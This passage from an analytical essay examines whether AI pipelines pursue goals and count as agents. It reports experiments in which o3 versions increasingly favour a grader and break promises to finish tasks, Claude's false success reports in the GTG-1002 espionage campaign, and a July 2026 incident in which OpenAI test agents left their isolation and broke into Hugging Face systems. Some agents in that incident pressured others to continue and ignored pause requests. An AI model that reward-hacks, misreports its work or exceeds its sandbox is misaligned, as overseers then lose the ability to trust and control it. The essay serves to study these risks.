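Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to train a classifier to recognize goal-directedness in general rather than a particular goal. They reasoned that a system rewarded in only a few situations has to look further ahead than one rewarded everywhere. They trained versions of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving some versions feedback on every token (a word or part of one) and others feedback on a single token picked at random. The classifier could use the activations to distinguish the two kinds of version, even when they had trained on a different set of problems. Its accuracy was above 70 percent for the versions with feedback on every token.

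The labels are weak because nobody had shown that feedback on one token makes a model more goal-directed, and predicting one random token takes no more foresight than predicting all of them. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognize a training method rather than goal-directedness. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it is hard to establish which systems are goal-directed, and they call their results preliminary.

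Rajcic and Søgaard object more broadly that different systems can pursue the same goal through quite different internal mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and found that a classifier did no better than chance at identifying a network's task from its weights. This result applies less to the probes in the grid experiment, which read the activations of a single model with fixed weights. But it is a good reason not to train a probe on one model and trust it on another. An investigator would need a separate probe for each model in a pipeline that calls several, as exploit_agent did.

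Rajcic and Søgaard also describe research on mice whose brain cells tracked their progress through a task. The mice could reach the end without representing it explicitly. A probe designed to detect only an explicit representation of the end might therefore find nothing in a system that reliably reaches it.

### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Another approach is to change what a model believes and watch what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to separate two goals that normally lead to the same behaviour. Many models go through reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which an automated grader scores their work and high scores make similar work more likely. Developers hope the model learns to do what its users want, but it could instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards.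 As long as the grader rewards what users want, both kinds of model act alike, so we can't tell them apart by watching them work.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, made the two goals conflict in the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewarded single quotation marks in program code, while OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones. In the documents for the other, these preferences were reversed. The model is following the grader if each copy adopts the style it believes the grader rewards, and the leadership if each adopts the style it believes the leadership wants.

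Both beliefs are necessary. If the documents mentioned only the grader's preference for single quotation marks, the model might assume that users liked them too and use them for the users' sake. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early trials. They used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt, or recognize a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

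They checked the method on three models they had trained, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of the four sets of tasks, possibly because its training had been the least successful.

The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Results for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership, changed little during the run.

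The researchers then tested a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could complete the task only with that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
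|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's belief about the grader largely determined whether it kept its word. This causal evidence is half of what the mechanistic account requires, and the grid experiment could not provide it. The method doesn't show where in the model the belief is stored.

The result comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming tasks. The documents also had side effects, since both early copies broke the promise much less often than the same version had before reading them. If the two copies of another model behaved alike, this could mean either that the model doesn't follow the grader or that the documents didn't convince it.

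Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's probes of Claude Fable 5 during training showed that it represented tasks differently depending on how easily it could cheat on them. When Anthropic altered the activations to work against the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

A similar pair of goals may coincide in an attack. Claude's false reports of success in GTG-1002 could mean it was trying to look successful to whoever read them, or they could be ordinary errors. We can't tell which from the published record, because it has no comparison of how Claude behaved when it expected someone to check its results and when it didn't.

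### Working from logs alone

Most investigators will not have the model's weights, which rules out probes, patching and training on invented documents. They can still read the code and stored prompts. If they can call the same model, they can also send it recorded inputs with one thing changed, such as the operator's stated aim, and see whether it picks a different next step. They need to repeat each test many times, since a model may answer the same input differently each time. The company that supplies the model has the weights, so it can also use the methods that require them, and it may have more complete logs.

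The log may also include the model's written reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer or act. In one test, a user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, while stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model wrote that it would satisfy the grader and disregard the request, but its answer alone would have looked like a mistake.

Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's written reasoning. In a variant of their task that hid parts of the grid, the model kept returning to places it had already visited. Its reasoning was almost entirely about the next step and rarely mentioned earlier ones, which helps explain the repeated visits.

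Written reasoning still can't settle whether a model has a goal, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so in at least 7 percent of runs they acted without writing any such reasoning. Using a monitor that reads activations, Anthropic also found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading.

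Conversely, a model sometimes writes down reasons that don't clearly lead to what it does next. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that interpreting such text by hand is also quite subjective. One precaution, as with the two halves of a log, is to predict the next action from the reasoning before looking at the action itself.

In the session that Unit 42 recovered, the model's switch to a second product matched the reasons it had written down. The match would be stronger evidence of a goal if someone reran the step with a much more favourable estimate for the first product and the model stayed with it. If the model still switched, the reasons it wrote down probably didn't cause the switch.

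Reasoning that a pipeline saves and sends back to the model deserves particular attention because it can directly affect later choices. The open version of the mailing pipeline keeps notes. Suppose they contain the line "people who used the form still need to send a copy by email", and the log shows that the orchestration logic included it in every later call. An investigator could change the line to "people who used the form need nothing more" in a test copy of the pipeline. If the pipeline then stopped sending requests for copies, the original line, a readable statement of what remained to be done, would have been helping to cause its choices. That line would be an inner state of the kind the mechanistic account requires, stored in a text file outside the model.

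## Finding which part of the pipeline holds the goal

A notes file can contain a line describing what remains to be done, but the file doesn't choose anything. The goal might instead belong to the model that reads the line, the orchestration logic that keeps supplying it, or the operator whose wishes it records. One way to decide is to ask which of them would act differently if the usual way of reaching the goal stopped working.

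*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit is an agent in this sense, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to fit a pipe cuts the flow of water as well as a plug would, but it is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

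Kenton and colleagues point out that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices uses only what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock as an agent. Their own test, like a disturbance test, depends on what the system would do under other conditions, but it identifies the part whose rule changes rather than measuring how much success survives.

### Mechanism variables and the search for agents

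Kenton and colleagues explain their method with a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right. Because of ice, it moves in the chosen direction 75 percent of the time and slips the other way 25 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and on the left otherwise. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left 30 percent.

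The example has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which is the rule that determines it. For the choice, this is the mouse's policy; for the position, it is the chance of slipping; and for getting the cheese, it is the chance that the cheese is on the right.

An experimenter can interfere with either kind of variable. Pushing the mouse to the left once changes its position in that run, but gives it no reason to choose differently next time. Changing how the ice behaves in every run changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about it over many runs. If the ice sent the mouse the wrong way 75 percent of the time, choosing left would become the better option, and a mouse that was after the cheese would switch.

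The discovery procedure has three steps:

1. The experimenter holds everything fixed except two variables, changes one of them, and checks whether the other responds. Repeating this for every pair, mechanisms included, shows that the mouse's policy responds both to the ice and to the usual place of the cheese.
2. The experimenter then cuts some of the links to find out why the policy responds. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so its position was only a means. If its choice no longer affects anything, it stops adjusting to the cheese as well, so it had been adjusting for the sake of the result.
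3. Finally, the experimenter assigns the roles. A variable whose rule adjusts for the sake of a result is a decision, and the result is a utility, meaning something the agent values for itself. Decisions and utilities that are linked in this way belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right agents under certain assumptions, for example that every agent learns of each change and always makes the best choice available. An investigator can't meet these conditions with the log of a finished campaign, but can run parts of the procedure on a test copy of a pipeline or use it as a thought experiment.

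The answer also depends on which variables the investigator includes. If a description of an extortion campaign leaves out payment, the procedure will identify whatever leads to payment, such as locking the files, as the attackers' goal.

### Counting the process that made the system

Miehling and colleagues' thermostat with the miswired heater is not an agent by this definition either. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater cooled the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say much the same about reinforcement learning, where training adapts a policy to the training environment but the finished policy generally doesn't adapt further.

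This helps an investigator decide where to look, though it may seem too generous, since almost any useful object becomes part of an agent once we include its makers. If an operator rewrote a script after each failure, comparing the successive versions shows an adjustment that no single version contains.

A language model is harder to classify. Its weights usually stay the same throughout a campaign, so one could say that its policy never changes and that news is just another input. One could also say that the instructions and notes in its prompt help set its policy for that campaign, so news can change it.

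MacDermott and colleagues raise this difficulty as a general objection. Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. Their procedure finds an agent in the mouse example if the diagram includes mechanism variables, but not if it describes the same causes without them. For a campaign, counting the prompt as part of what sets the policy is more useful, because the investigator wants to know whether the remaining choices would change. The investigator should record this assumption, since another investigator could reasonably make a different one.

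### Making the current message useless

Suppose every message from the example mailing pipeline offers a voucher for a chain of bookshops, and then the chain closes. People stop replying to messages that mention the voucher, although they would still reply to a plain request. The investigator reproduces this in a test copy of the pipeline with invented addresses.

In the fixed version, the script keeps calling the model with the same instructions, and the model keeps offering the voucher. Nothing in the pipeline changes until the operator notices that no one is replying and rewrites the script. The operator and the script together pursue replies, just as a thermostat and its designers together keep a room warm.

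In the menu version, the model can adapt only by choosing a different option from the list. To test whether it does, the investigator gives it the records of 100 silent addresses under four conditions and counts how often it picks "write a different message". In two of the conditions, the record states that a fault will stop all mail from leaving, whatever the model picks. The pipeline and these figures are invented.

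| What the record states | Voucher is valid | Bookshops have closed |
|---|---|---|
| Mail leaves as usual | 20 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| No mail will leave | 4 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

The news about the bookshops raises the count by 65 when mail leaves as usual, but by only 1 when the model's choice can't affect anything. The model was therefore adjusting the count for the sake of something the mail would bring about, which is what the second step of Kenton and colleagues' procedure is meant to detect. If the count had risen by 65 in both cases, the model might just have been reacting to the word "closed".

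In the open version, the model changes the plan without needing the operator to do anything. It drops the voucher, tries two new requests on 50 addresses each, and leaves the rest of the list until the results show which works better.

The operator still has a goal of their own, because people usually want replies for some further reason. Suppose the operator needs them for a report. Other changes then show how far each part adapts.

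| What changes | Fixed version | Menu version | Open version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current message stops working | Operator adapts | Model adapts, within the list | Model adapts |
| Only a step that is not on the menu would work | Operator adapts | Operator adapts | Model adapts, if its tools allow |
| Nobody needs the report any more | Operator adapts | Operator adapts | Operator adapts |

If nobody needs the report, the operator loses interest in replies, but the open version keeps writing to people until somebody stops it or tells the model that the report isn't needed. The model is pursuing replies, while the operator is pursuing a report and wants replies only to produce it. So who has the goal may differ for each step in the chain.

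In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, their procedure wrongly classifies a robot and the human it helps as a single agent because they have the same utility. It would do the same with the operator and the model in the open version, since both adapt to get replies. The investigator can separate them by changing the instructions so that the operator wants complaints instead. If the model switches to collecting complaints, it was pursuing replies only because the operator had asked for them.

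### A whole with a goal that none of its parts has

A pipeline can also have a goal that none of its parts has. Kenton and colleagues' example is the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only goal is to predict accurately. The actor's only goal is to pick the action with the highest prediction. Neither has the goal of getting as much reward as possible, but the system they form does.

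A mailing pipeline could work in the same way. One model estimates the chance that each draft will get a reply, and another sends the draft with the highest estimate. When the bookshops close, the first model lowers its estimate for the voucher from 6 percent to zero, and the second switches to a plain request with an estimate of 4 percent. If someone had frozen the estimates before the closure, the second model would have kept offering the voucher. The first model would fully meet its aim if it correctly predicted that nobody would ever reply, so the pursuit of replies comes from the way the two models are connected.

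*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) provides the general rule that Kenton and colleagues lacked. It treats several parts as one agent if a simpler description, with one agent pursuing one goal, correctly predicts what the parts do together, including after someone interferes with them. The paper proves that the actor-critic system meets this condition, with reward as its goal.

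The paper also proves a result in the other direction. If none of the parts ever changes its rule, then under certain conditions the whole is not an agent either, except in a trivial sense in which anything counts. One condition is that the simpler description keeps all the information the choice depends on. This result fits the fixed version, where the script and the model keep following the same rules whatever happens. An investigator can't turn them into an agent by describing them together, and has to include the operator.

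How the parts of a system combine matters as much as their individual goals. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether treating each country as one agent predicted the new result better than assuming nothing had changed. Treating countries as agents reduced the error by 88.6 percent when they adopted the median vote, but increased it by 9.3 percent when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. The increase may be partly because chance is hard to predict, but it is also a good reason not to describe such a country as wanting anything in particular. In a pipeline, the orchestration logic corresponds to the voting system.

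The philosopher Christian List also notes, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose the pipeline asks three models whether to write to someone again. It should write again only if the person has read the first message, still works at the same place and has not answered elsewhere. The pipeline takes a majority vote on each condition.

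| | Has read the message | Still works there | Has not answered elsewhere | Write again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pipeline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pipeline writes again, although every model thinks it shouldn't. Someone who read only the models' verdicts would be unable to explain why.

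### Whose goal was the espionage in GTG-1002?

The decision table for GTG-1002 suggests a similar gap, since people set the purpose but Claude chose most of the technical steps. An instance of Claude identifying a server's services did not need to know the reason for the request, and even an instance that divided up a whole attack could have worked from the operators' lies about the attack's purpose. So quite possibly no model call represented espionage, even though the calls together served it.

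On the first reading, the goal belonged to the operators and the pipeline was their tool. If the operators had obtained the same secrets from somebody else, they would presumably have called off the campaign or chosen new targets. Nothing Anthropic published suggests that Claude or the orchestration logic would have detected this. The pipeline also could not have completed an attack by itself, because of its authorization gates.

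A long-standing objection to group agency supports this reading. Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that the philosopher Manuel Velasquez held that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. The corporation carries out and shapes their intentions, but has intentions of its own only in an "as if" sense. This view fits the espionage well, because it originated with people, but it fits less well with the hundreds of technical choices that originated in model calls and that people neither made nor foresaw.

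The second reading is that the pipeline as a whole had the goal. List, drawing on his work with Pettit, holds that an intentional agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. No single part of the GTG-1002 pipeline clearly had all three, but the whole arguably did. Its stored records tracked credentials and progress, its instructions set out what each phase was to achieve, and Claude's tool calls acted on both. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the same theory to future collectives of AI systems, such as fully automated corporations, which might have beliefs and goals distinct from those of their parts.

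List also argues that group agents are real. If we can't explain what a firm or a state does without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it is one. He excludes striking workers and crowds of pedestrians, because we can explain what they do by describing the individuals. By this standard, the case for the GTG-1002 pipeline is mixed. The operators' wishes explain why it attacked those organizations and no others. But to explain why it tried another set of credentials when one failed, it is more natural to say that the pipeline was trying to get into the network.

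A pipeline may count as an agent even if it can't revise its own aims. A company can leave an unprofitable business, and a church can change its doctrine, but the GTG-1002 pipeline had no procedure for deciding when to stop spying. According to *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023), however, an agent's goals may be fixed or flexible, and an agent can be so simple that it has only one. Pettit's example is a robot that stands up bottles and cups lying on a table. It counts as an agent because it adjusts to the size, shape and position of each object, even though its builders chose the goal and it can't choose another.

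If the reply is right, a pipeline can have a goal even if its aim is fixed. But that doesn't mean the goal originated in the pipeline, just as the robot's goal of standing bottles up came from whoever built it.

Other parts of Pettit's account are harder for the pipeline to satisfy. He contrasts a company with strangers on a beach who form a chain to save a drowning child. The strangers act together, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would have done if there had been a life raft. A company has standing procedures for deciding how to pursue its purposes when circumstances change. In GTG-1002, the pipeline had something similar within each phase, but people made the larger decisions.

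Pettit also expects an agent to form its beliefs reliably, at least in normal circumstances. Claude's false reports make it doubtful that the pipeline was an agent by his standard. They also suggest that the people were part of the system that reliably pursued secrets.

Claude would not have belonged to that group the way an employee belongs to a company. In Pettit's view, people belong to a group agent only if they at least foresee that what they do contributes to it, and the operators had kept Claude from knowing that its work did. His example of an ant colony is a closer comparison, because the colony acts for discernible ends although the ants play their parts more or less mechanically.

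The goal in GTG-1002 is therefore best described as split between the operators and the pipeline. The operators were seeking intelligence, and would have sought it by other means if the pipeline had failed. Between approvals, the pipeline pursued the narrower goals of each phase, such as access to a particular network. The evidence for the pipeline's goals is weaker because it comes only from Anthropic's summary.

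### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on a benchmark of difficult cybersecurity tasks. The agents, OpenAI's term for the copies of the models working on the tasks, were meant to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they communicated with one another, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked for an intrusion. An unreleased OpenAI research model was responsible for most of this activity.

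| Decision | GTG-1002 | July 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|
| The original task | People | People |
| Whether to break into another organization | People | Agents |
| Which organization | People | Agents |
| Whether to go on after a pause | People, at each gate | In one case, an agent acting on another agent's word |
| Whether to stop | The operators, or Anthropic | OpenAI's staff, though some agents refused to take part |

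The tool reading fails for the second and third rows, because what happened in them can't be explained by what any person wanted. OpenAI describes the agents as taking "dangerous actions that no human directed". A person had set a task, and agents that were struggling with it resorted to an intrusion as one way to try to complete it.

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever correctly answered 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. We would expect this if the agents turned to other methods when the ordinary one failed, although hard tasks also give agents more to discuss.

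Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that independent reviewers who read the agents' reasoning found a somewhat different motive from the one first reported. Under either motive, the intrusion was a means of doing well on the benchmark. The agents were mistaken about how OpenAI scored the tasks, and their efforts did not improve their results, but a system, like a person, can choose a means based on a false belief.

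What the agents' training rewarded may also partly explain the intrusion, even though nobody designed the training to produce one. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had reinforced them. It thinks this may have made the model more likely to act in similar ways during the tests.

Some of the agents' goals also changed. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused, but went ahead after another agent told it to. Others stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and began gathering whatever might be useful to the group. A few refused to join, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

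For much of what happened, it is safer to say that many agents had similar goals and passed some of them on than to say that the group as a whole had a goal. The agents divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm", but they also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause, so treating them as a single agent would often have led to wrong predictions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats a group's goals as separate from its abilities, so poor coordination alone doesn't rule out a shared goal, though it does make one harder to establish.

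### Telling set ends, chosen means and added ends apart

Fourie uses the term "instrumental goal" for a goal that is useful to an AI system in reaching its programmed goal, although nobody programmed it. An investigator has to distinguish such a goal both from the ends that people set and from anything the model pursues for its own sake. The second step of Kenton and colleagues' procedure provides a rule:

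- It is an end set by people if an instruction, a stored prompt or the code specifies it, and the system's choices change when someone changes that specification.
- It is a means chosen by a model if nobody specified it and the model drops it on learning that it no longer helps with the set end.
- It is an end the model added if nobody specified it and the model keeps adjusting its choices toward it, even though it knows that this no longer helps with the set end and is able to stop.

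Suppose the open version of the mailing pipeline starts collecting information about people's hobbies, which the operator never asked for. The investigator tells the model that every message will have the same wording from now on, so the information can't affect the replies. If the model stops collecting it, the information was a means. If the model keeps collecting it, and looks for another source when the investigator removes the first, then collecting the information has become an end in itself.

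Looking for another source matters because a habit can also persist after it stops being useful. The model in Arghal and colleagues' grid experiment may have collected useless keys out of habit. If it had taken longer detours as the researchers moved a key farther away, habit would have been a less likely explanation.

The rule also requires the model to know that the means has become useless. The agents in the July incident didn't know that their efforts had become useless, so their persistence is not evidence of an added end. The agents that gathered access for the group are stronger candidates for having one. One of them wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work, so it apparently knew that it had left its task. To find out whether access had become an end, someone would have to put similar agents in a closed test, tell them that more access could no longer help any of them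 with a task, and see whether they still tried to get it.

Under the rule, the theft of intelligence in GTG-1002 was an end set for Claude, and most of Claude's technical steps were means it chose. Only its false reports of success might suggest that it added an end of its own.

A goal that a model adds to a campaign may have originated before the campaign began. For example, a model like the late version of o3 might pursue a grader's approval during someone's mailing campaign, even though the operator never set that goal. The investigator should record that the model added the goal to the campaign and list training as its probable source.

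## Deciding whether a goal-directed pipeline is also an agent

A torpedo steers toward a ship that someone else chose, and few people would call it an agent. A pipeline that pursues replies or network access might be no more of an agent than the torpedo. Whether it is one depends on what agency requires beyond goal-directedness, and standards differ between fields. The conference report *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) describes a tension between these standards. AI researchers often call a system an agent without supposing that it has a point of view or moral responsibility, whereas philosophers usually expect more.

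### Beliefs and desires that cause an action

Much of the philosophy of action starts from Donald Davidson's work in the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, Davidson held that people act when a desire and a belief cause what they do and make sense of it from their point of view. For example, someone flips a switch because they want light and believe the switch will provide it.

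The desire and belief must also cause the action in the right way. Suppose a model's plan for a reminder is so long that it crashes the program, and the program happens to send a reminder when it restarts. The plan caused the reminder, but the reasons in the plan were not why the pipeline sent it.

An action can be intentional under one description and not under another. In the encyclopedia's example, a person who means only to turn on a light also alerts a burglar, and alerting the burglar is still something they did. An instance of Claude that listed a server's services in GTG-1002 may have been in a similar position. If it could act intentionally at all, it listed the services intentionally and helped with espionage unintentionally. Its ignorance of the operators' purpose therefore doesn't show that it wasn't an agent.

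It is harder to say whether Claude had beliefs and desires. Davidson thought only human beings have them, because having them requires linguistic competence. That reason excludes a thermostat but no longer clearly excludes a system that can hold a conversation. The philosopher Grindrod argues that a model's words are about things in the world, because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that words could have meaning in this way without the model intending anything by them. It finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or forms of agency that people attribute to them. I would record this condition as unclear rather than failed, since weak evidence that Claude had beliefs isn't evidence that it had none.

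Davidson's account may also demand too much. Some animals seem to act without mentally representing what they want. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, finds that starting from human intentional action makes simpler forms of agency hard to explain. Davidson's defenders can answer that he described one important kind of agency and left room for others. But then a pipeline without beliefs could still be an agent of a simpler kind.

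### What a state means to the system

The philosopher Fred Dretske looked for agency in the history behind a piece of behaviour. *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) distinguishes a triggering cause, which comes just before an effect, from a structuring cause, which explains why that trigger produces that effect. When a thermostat turns on the heating, the trigger is the cold, and the structuring cause is whatever led the designer to wire it that way. The explanation for the wiring lies with the designer, who knew that the thermostat's reading would indicate the temperature.

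Dretske thought that an agent's behavior must be explained by what an inner state means to the system itself, and that this requires learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some, finds them tasty, and comes to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. It acquired the habit partly because the state occurs when red pellets are in view, so what the state indicates helps explain the pecking.

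Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should matter more than evolution or design. Butlin grants that the learning requirement needs more defence, but points out that without it, plants and simple devices would count as agents. The scarlet gilia, for example, has flowers that change colour in midsummer, so something inside it must respond to the season.

The builder wrote the three-day wait into the fixed version of the mailing pipeline, so the wait has the same kind of explanation as the thermostat's wiring. In the menu version, nobody wrote a rule connecting leave to waiting, so if the model reads that someone is on leave until Monday and chooses to wait, it is relying on what it learned in training. This choice could be an action under Dretske's conditions.

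Butlin thinks the conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets them because it learned to output "panda" when its internal state indicated a panda, yet it doesn't pursue any goal. He therefore also requires that the system be able to learn to take an action for the sake of what that action makes possible later. Reinforcement learning can teach this, because an action that brings no immediate reward may lead to a large one later. AlexNet could not learn it, because its label for one picture had no effect on which picture came next.

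A language model learns to predict text, and many models then go through reinforcement learning. To apply Butlin's condition, an investigator would need to know how the supplier trained the model, which a campaign's log doesn't show.

### Norms of its own

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions that an agent must meet. It must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the boundary. It must be an active source of its interactions with those surroundings. It must also regulate those interactions by norms that come from its own organization.

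Their examples show why each condition matters. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremors, but the tremors don't serve any of the person's own norms. Staying warm is one of a kitten's own norms, but when its mother warms it, the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims toward food meets all three conditions, because it keeps itself alive by doing so.

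A system can be the source of an activity without supplying the energy for it. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements, and Barandiaran and colleagues want to count that as action. For the same reason, a pipeline that runs on rented computers and uses other people's mail servers could be the source of its activity.

The pipeline fails the other two conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues follow the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an artefact has only the identity that people give it. A table, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" because somebody finds it useful to group them. Similarly, an investigator decides whether the notes file is part of the pipeline. The pipeline's norms also come from outside it. If the open version gets no replies, it fails by the operator's standard but keeps running as well as before, whereas a bacterium that finds no food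 dies.

Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things. The mutually sustaining processes in their definition could be social habits rather than chemical reactions. A mailing pipeline would come closer to meeting that definition if its replies earned the money for its server, its parts kept one another running, and it could adjust its work to avoid running out of money. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) still treats agency as a kind of organized autonomy, in systems ranging from protocells to people.

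This account explains well why a bacterium, unlike a torpedo, has something at stake. It is a poor way to judge how hard a pipeline would be to stop, because a system with nothing at stake can still find a way around an obstacle.

### Functional agency

Miehling and colleagues use a less demanding standard, which they call functional agency and base on Kenton and colleagues' causal definition. Miehling and colleagues require a system to do three things:

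1. Generate actions toward an objective, using information from its environment.
2. Represent how actions relate to outcomes.
3. Adapt when that relation changes, so that it performs as well as before or better.

None of these conditions requires consciousness, a need to survive or a say in choosing the objective.

Systems can meet each condition to different degrees. A self-driving car can represent how steering will change its position, while a person can also imagine what would have happened if they had steered differently. A robotic gripper can update its own settings when one of its parts becomes less responsive.

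Miehling and colleagues rank a language model below a self-driving car on the second condition because they think it has only learned which responses tend to go with which prompts. This ranking seems too low for a model in the open version. When the model sends each of two wordings to 50 addresses, it runs an experiment on the effects of its own messages. The model's weights stay the same, but the pipeline now holds evidence about those effects and uses it for the rest of the list.

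Some critics would call even this a facade. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reports their argument that systems built on language models have no real autonomy, no long-term planning of their own, and no goals apart from their prompts. If a system's goals come only from its prompts, someone else set them, but functional agency allows that, and employees also work toward goals that others set. The objection about planning is weaker now than it was in 2025. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems to finish their tasks, and no person had directed them to.

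### Agency in several dimensions

Dung (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, doesn't look for one decisive requirement. He describes a system's agency by a profile along five dimensions.

| Dimension | What raises a system's level |
|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking the same states in many situations, and weighing the value of outcomes instead of acting from habit |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without someone's prompting, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge |
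| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help or supervision |
| Planning | Making decisions that build on one another over a long period |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on one's reasons and revise them |

Psychologists can test whether an animal's behaviour is habitual or goal-directed by making a food less desirable after the animal has learned to work for it. If the animal then works less for the food, the food's value was guiding its behaviour. An investigator could run a similar test on a pipeline by telling the model that replies from one group of people are now worthless and checking whether it stops writing to them.

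Dung counts one system as having more agency overall only if it is at least as high as the other on every dimension and higher on at least one, so many pairs of systems can't be ranked. He doesn't count a system without even minimal goal-directedness as an agent at all, however independently it moves. His example is a robot that chooses its movements at random.

Dung attributes no autonomy or efficacy to an unaided language model, since it runs only when prompted and returns only text. In a pipeline, the orchestration logic supplies the prompts and runs the tool calls, so the pipeline can have both properties once an operator has started it. An authorization gate removes some of the pipeline's efficacy, because the pipeline can't act at that point unless a person approves.

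### Playing a role

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argues that a language model is best understood as playing a role, and need not have the goals of the character it plays. A model that writes "I must get these replies" may be playing an eager campaign manager, just as it could play other characters.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives some support to this view. It explains that a model's beliefs depend on context far more than a person's or an animal's, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. But it does not conclude that models have no beliefs, and favours a view like Dennett's, on which a system can believe something without storing an explicit representation of it.

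While a model is playing a role, it may not matter much whether the goal is the character's or the model's own. A model playing a campaign manager sends real mail if the program runs its tool calls, and its next step is equally predictable whichever of the two we assume has the goal.

The two views predict different behaviour if the character changes. An investigator could give the model the same goal and tools in two runs, but describe it as an ambitious salesperson in one and as a clerk who dislikes bothering people in the other. If it works around the web form only as the salesperson, its persistence comes from the role. If it does so in both runs, the character matters less, though the model might still be playing a more general role, such as a helpful assistant.

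A role lasts for a whole campaign only if something maintains it, as the stored instructions and notes do in the open version. So even if Shanahan is right about the model, the pipeline as a whole could have a stable goal.

### Verdicts on the three versions

The table shows how each account applies to the running pipeline, without its operator. The same model appears in all three versions.

| What agency requires | Fixed version | Menu version | Open version |
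|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires that cause actions (Davidson) | No, except perhaps in the wording | Unclear | Unclear |
| Learned states that explain behaviour (Dretske) | Only in the wording | Probably, in choosing a step | Probably, in most choices |
| Learning to act for later results (Butlin's addition) | No | Depends on training | Depends on training |
| Individuality, activity and norms of its own | No | No | No |
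| Functional agency | No | Yes, within four options | Yes, within its tools |
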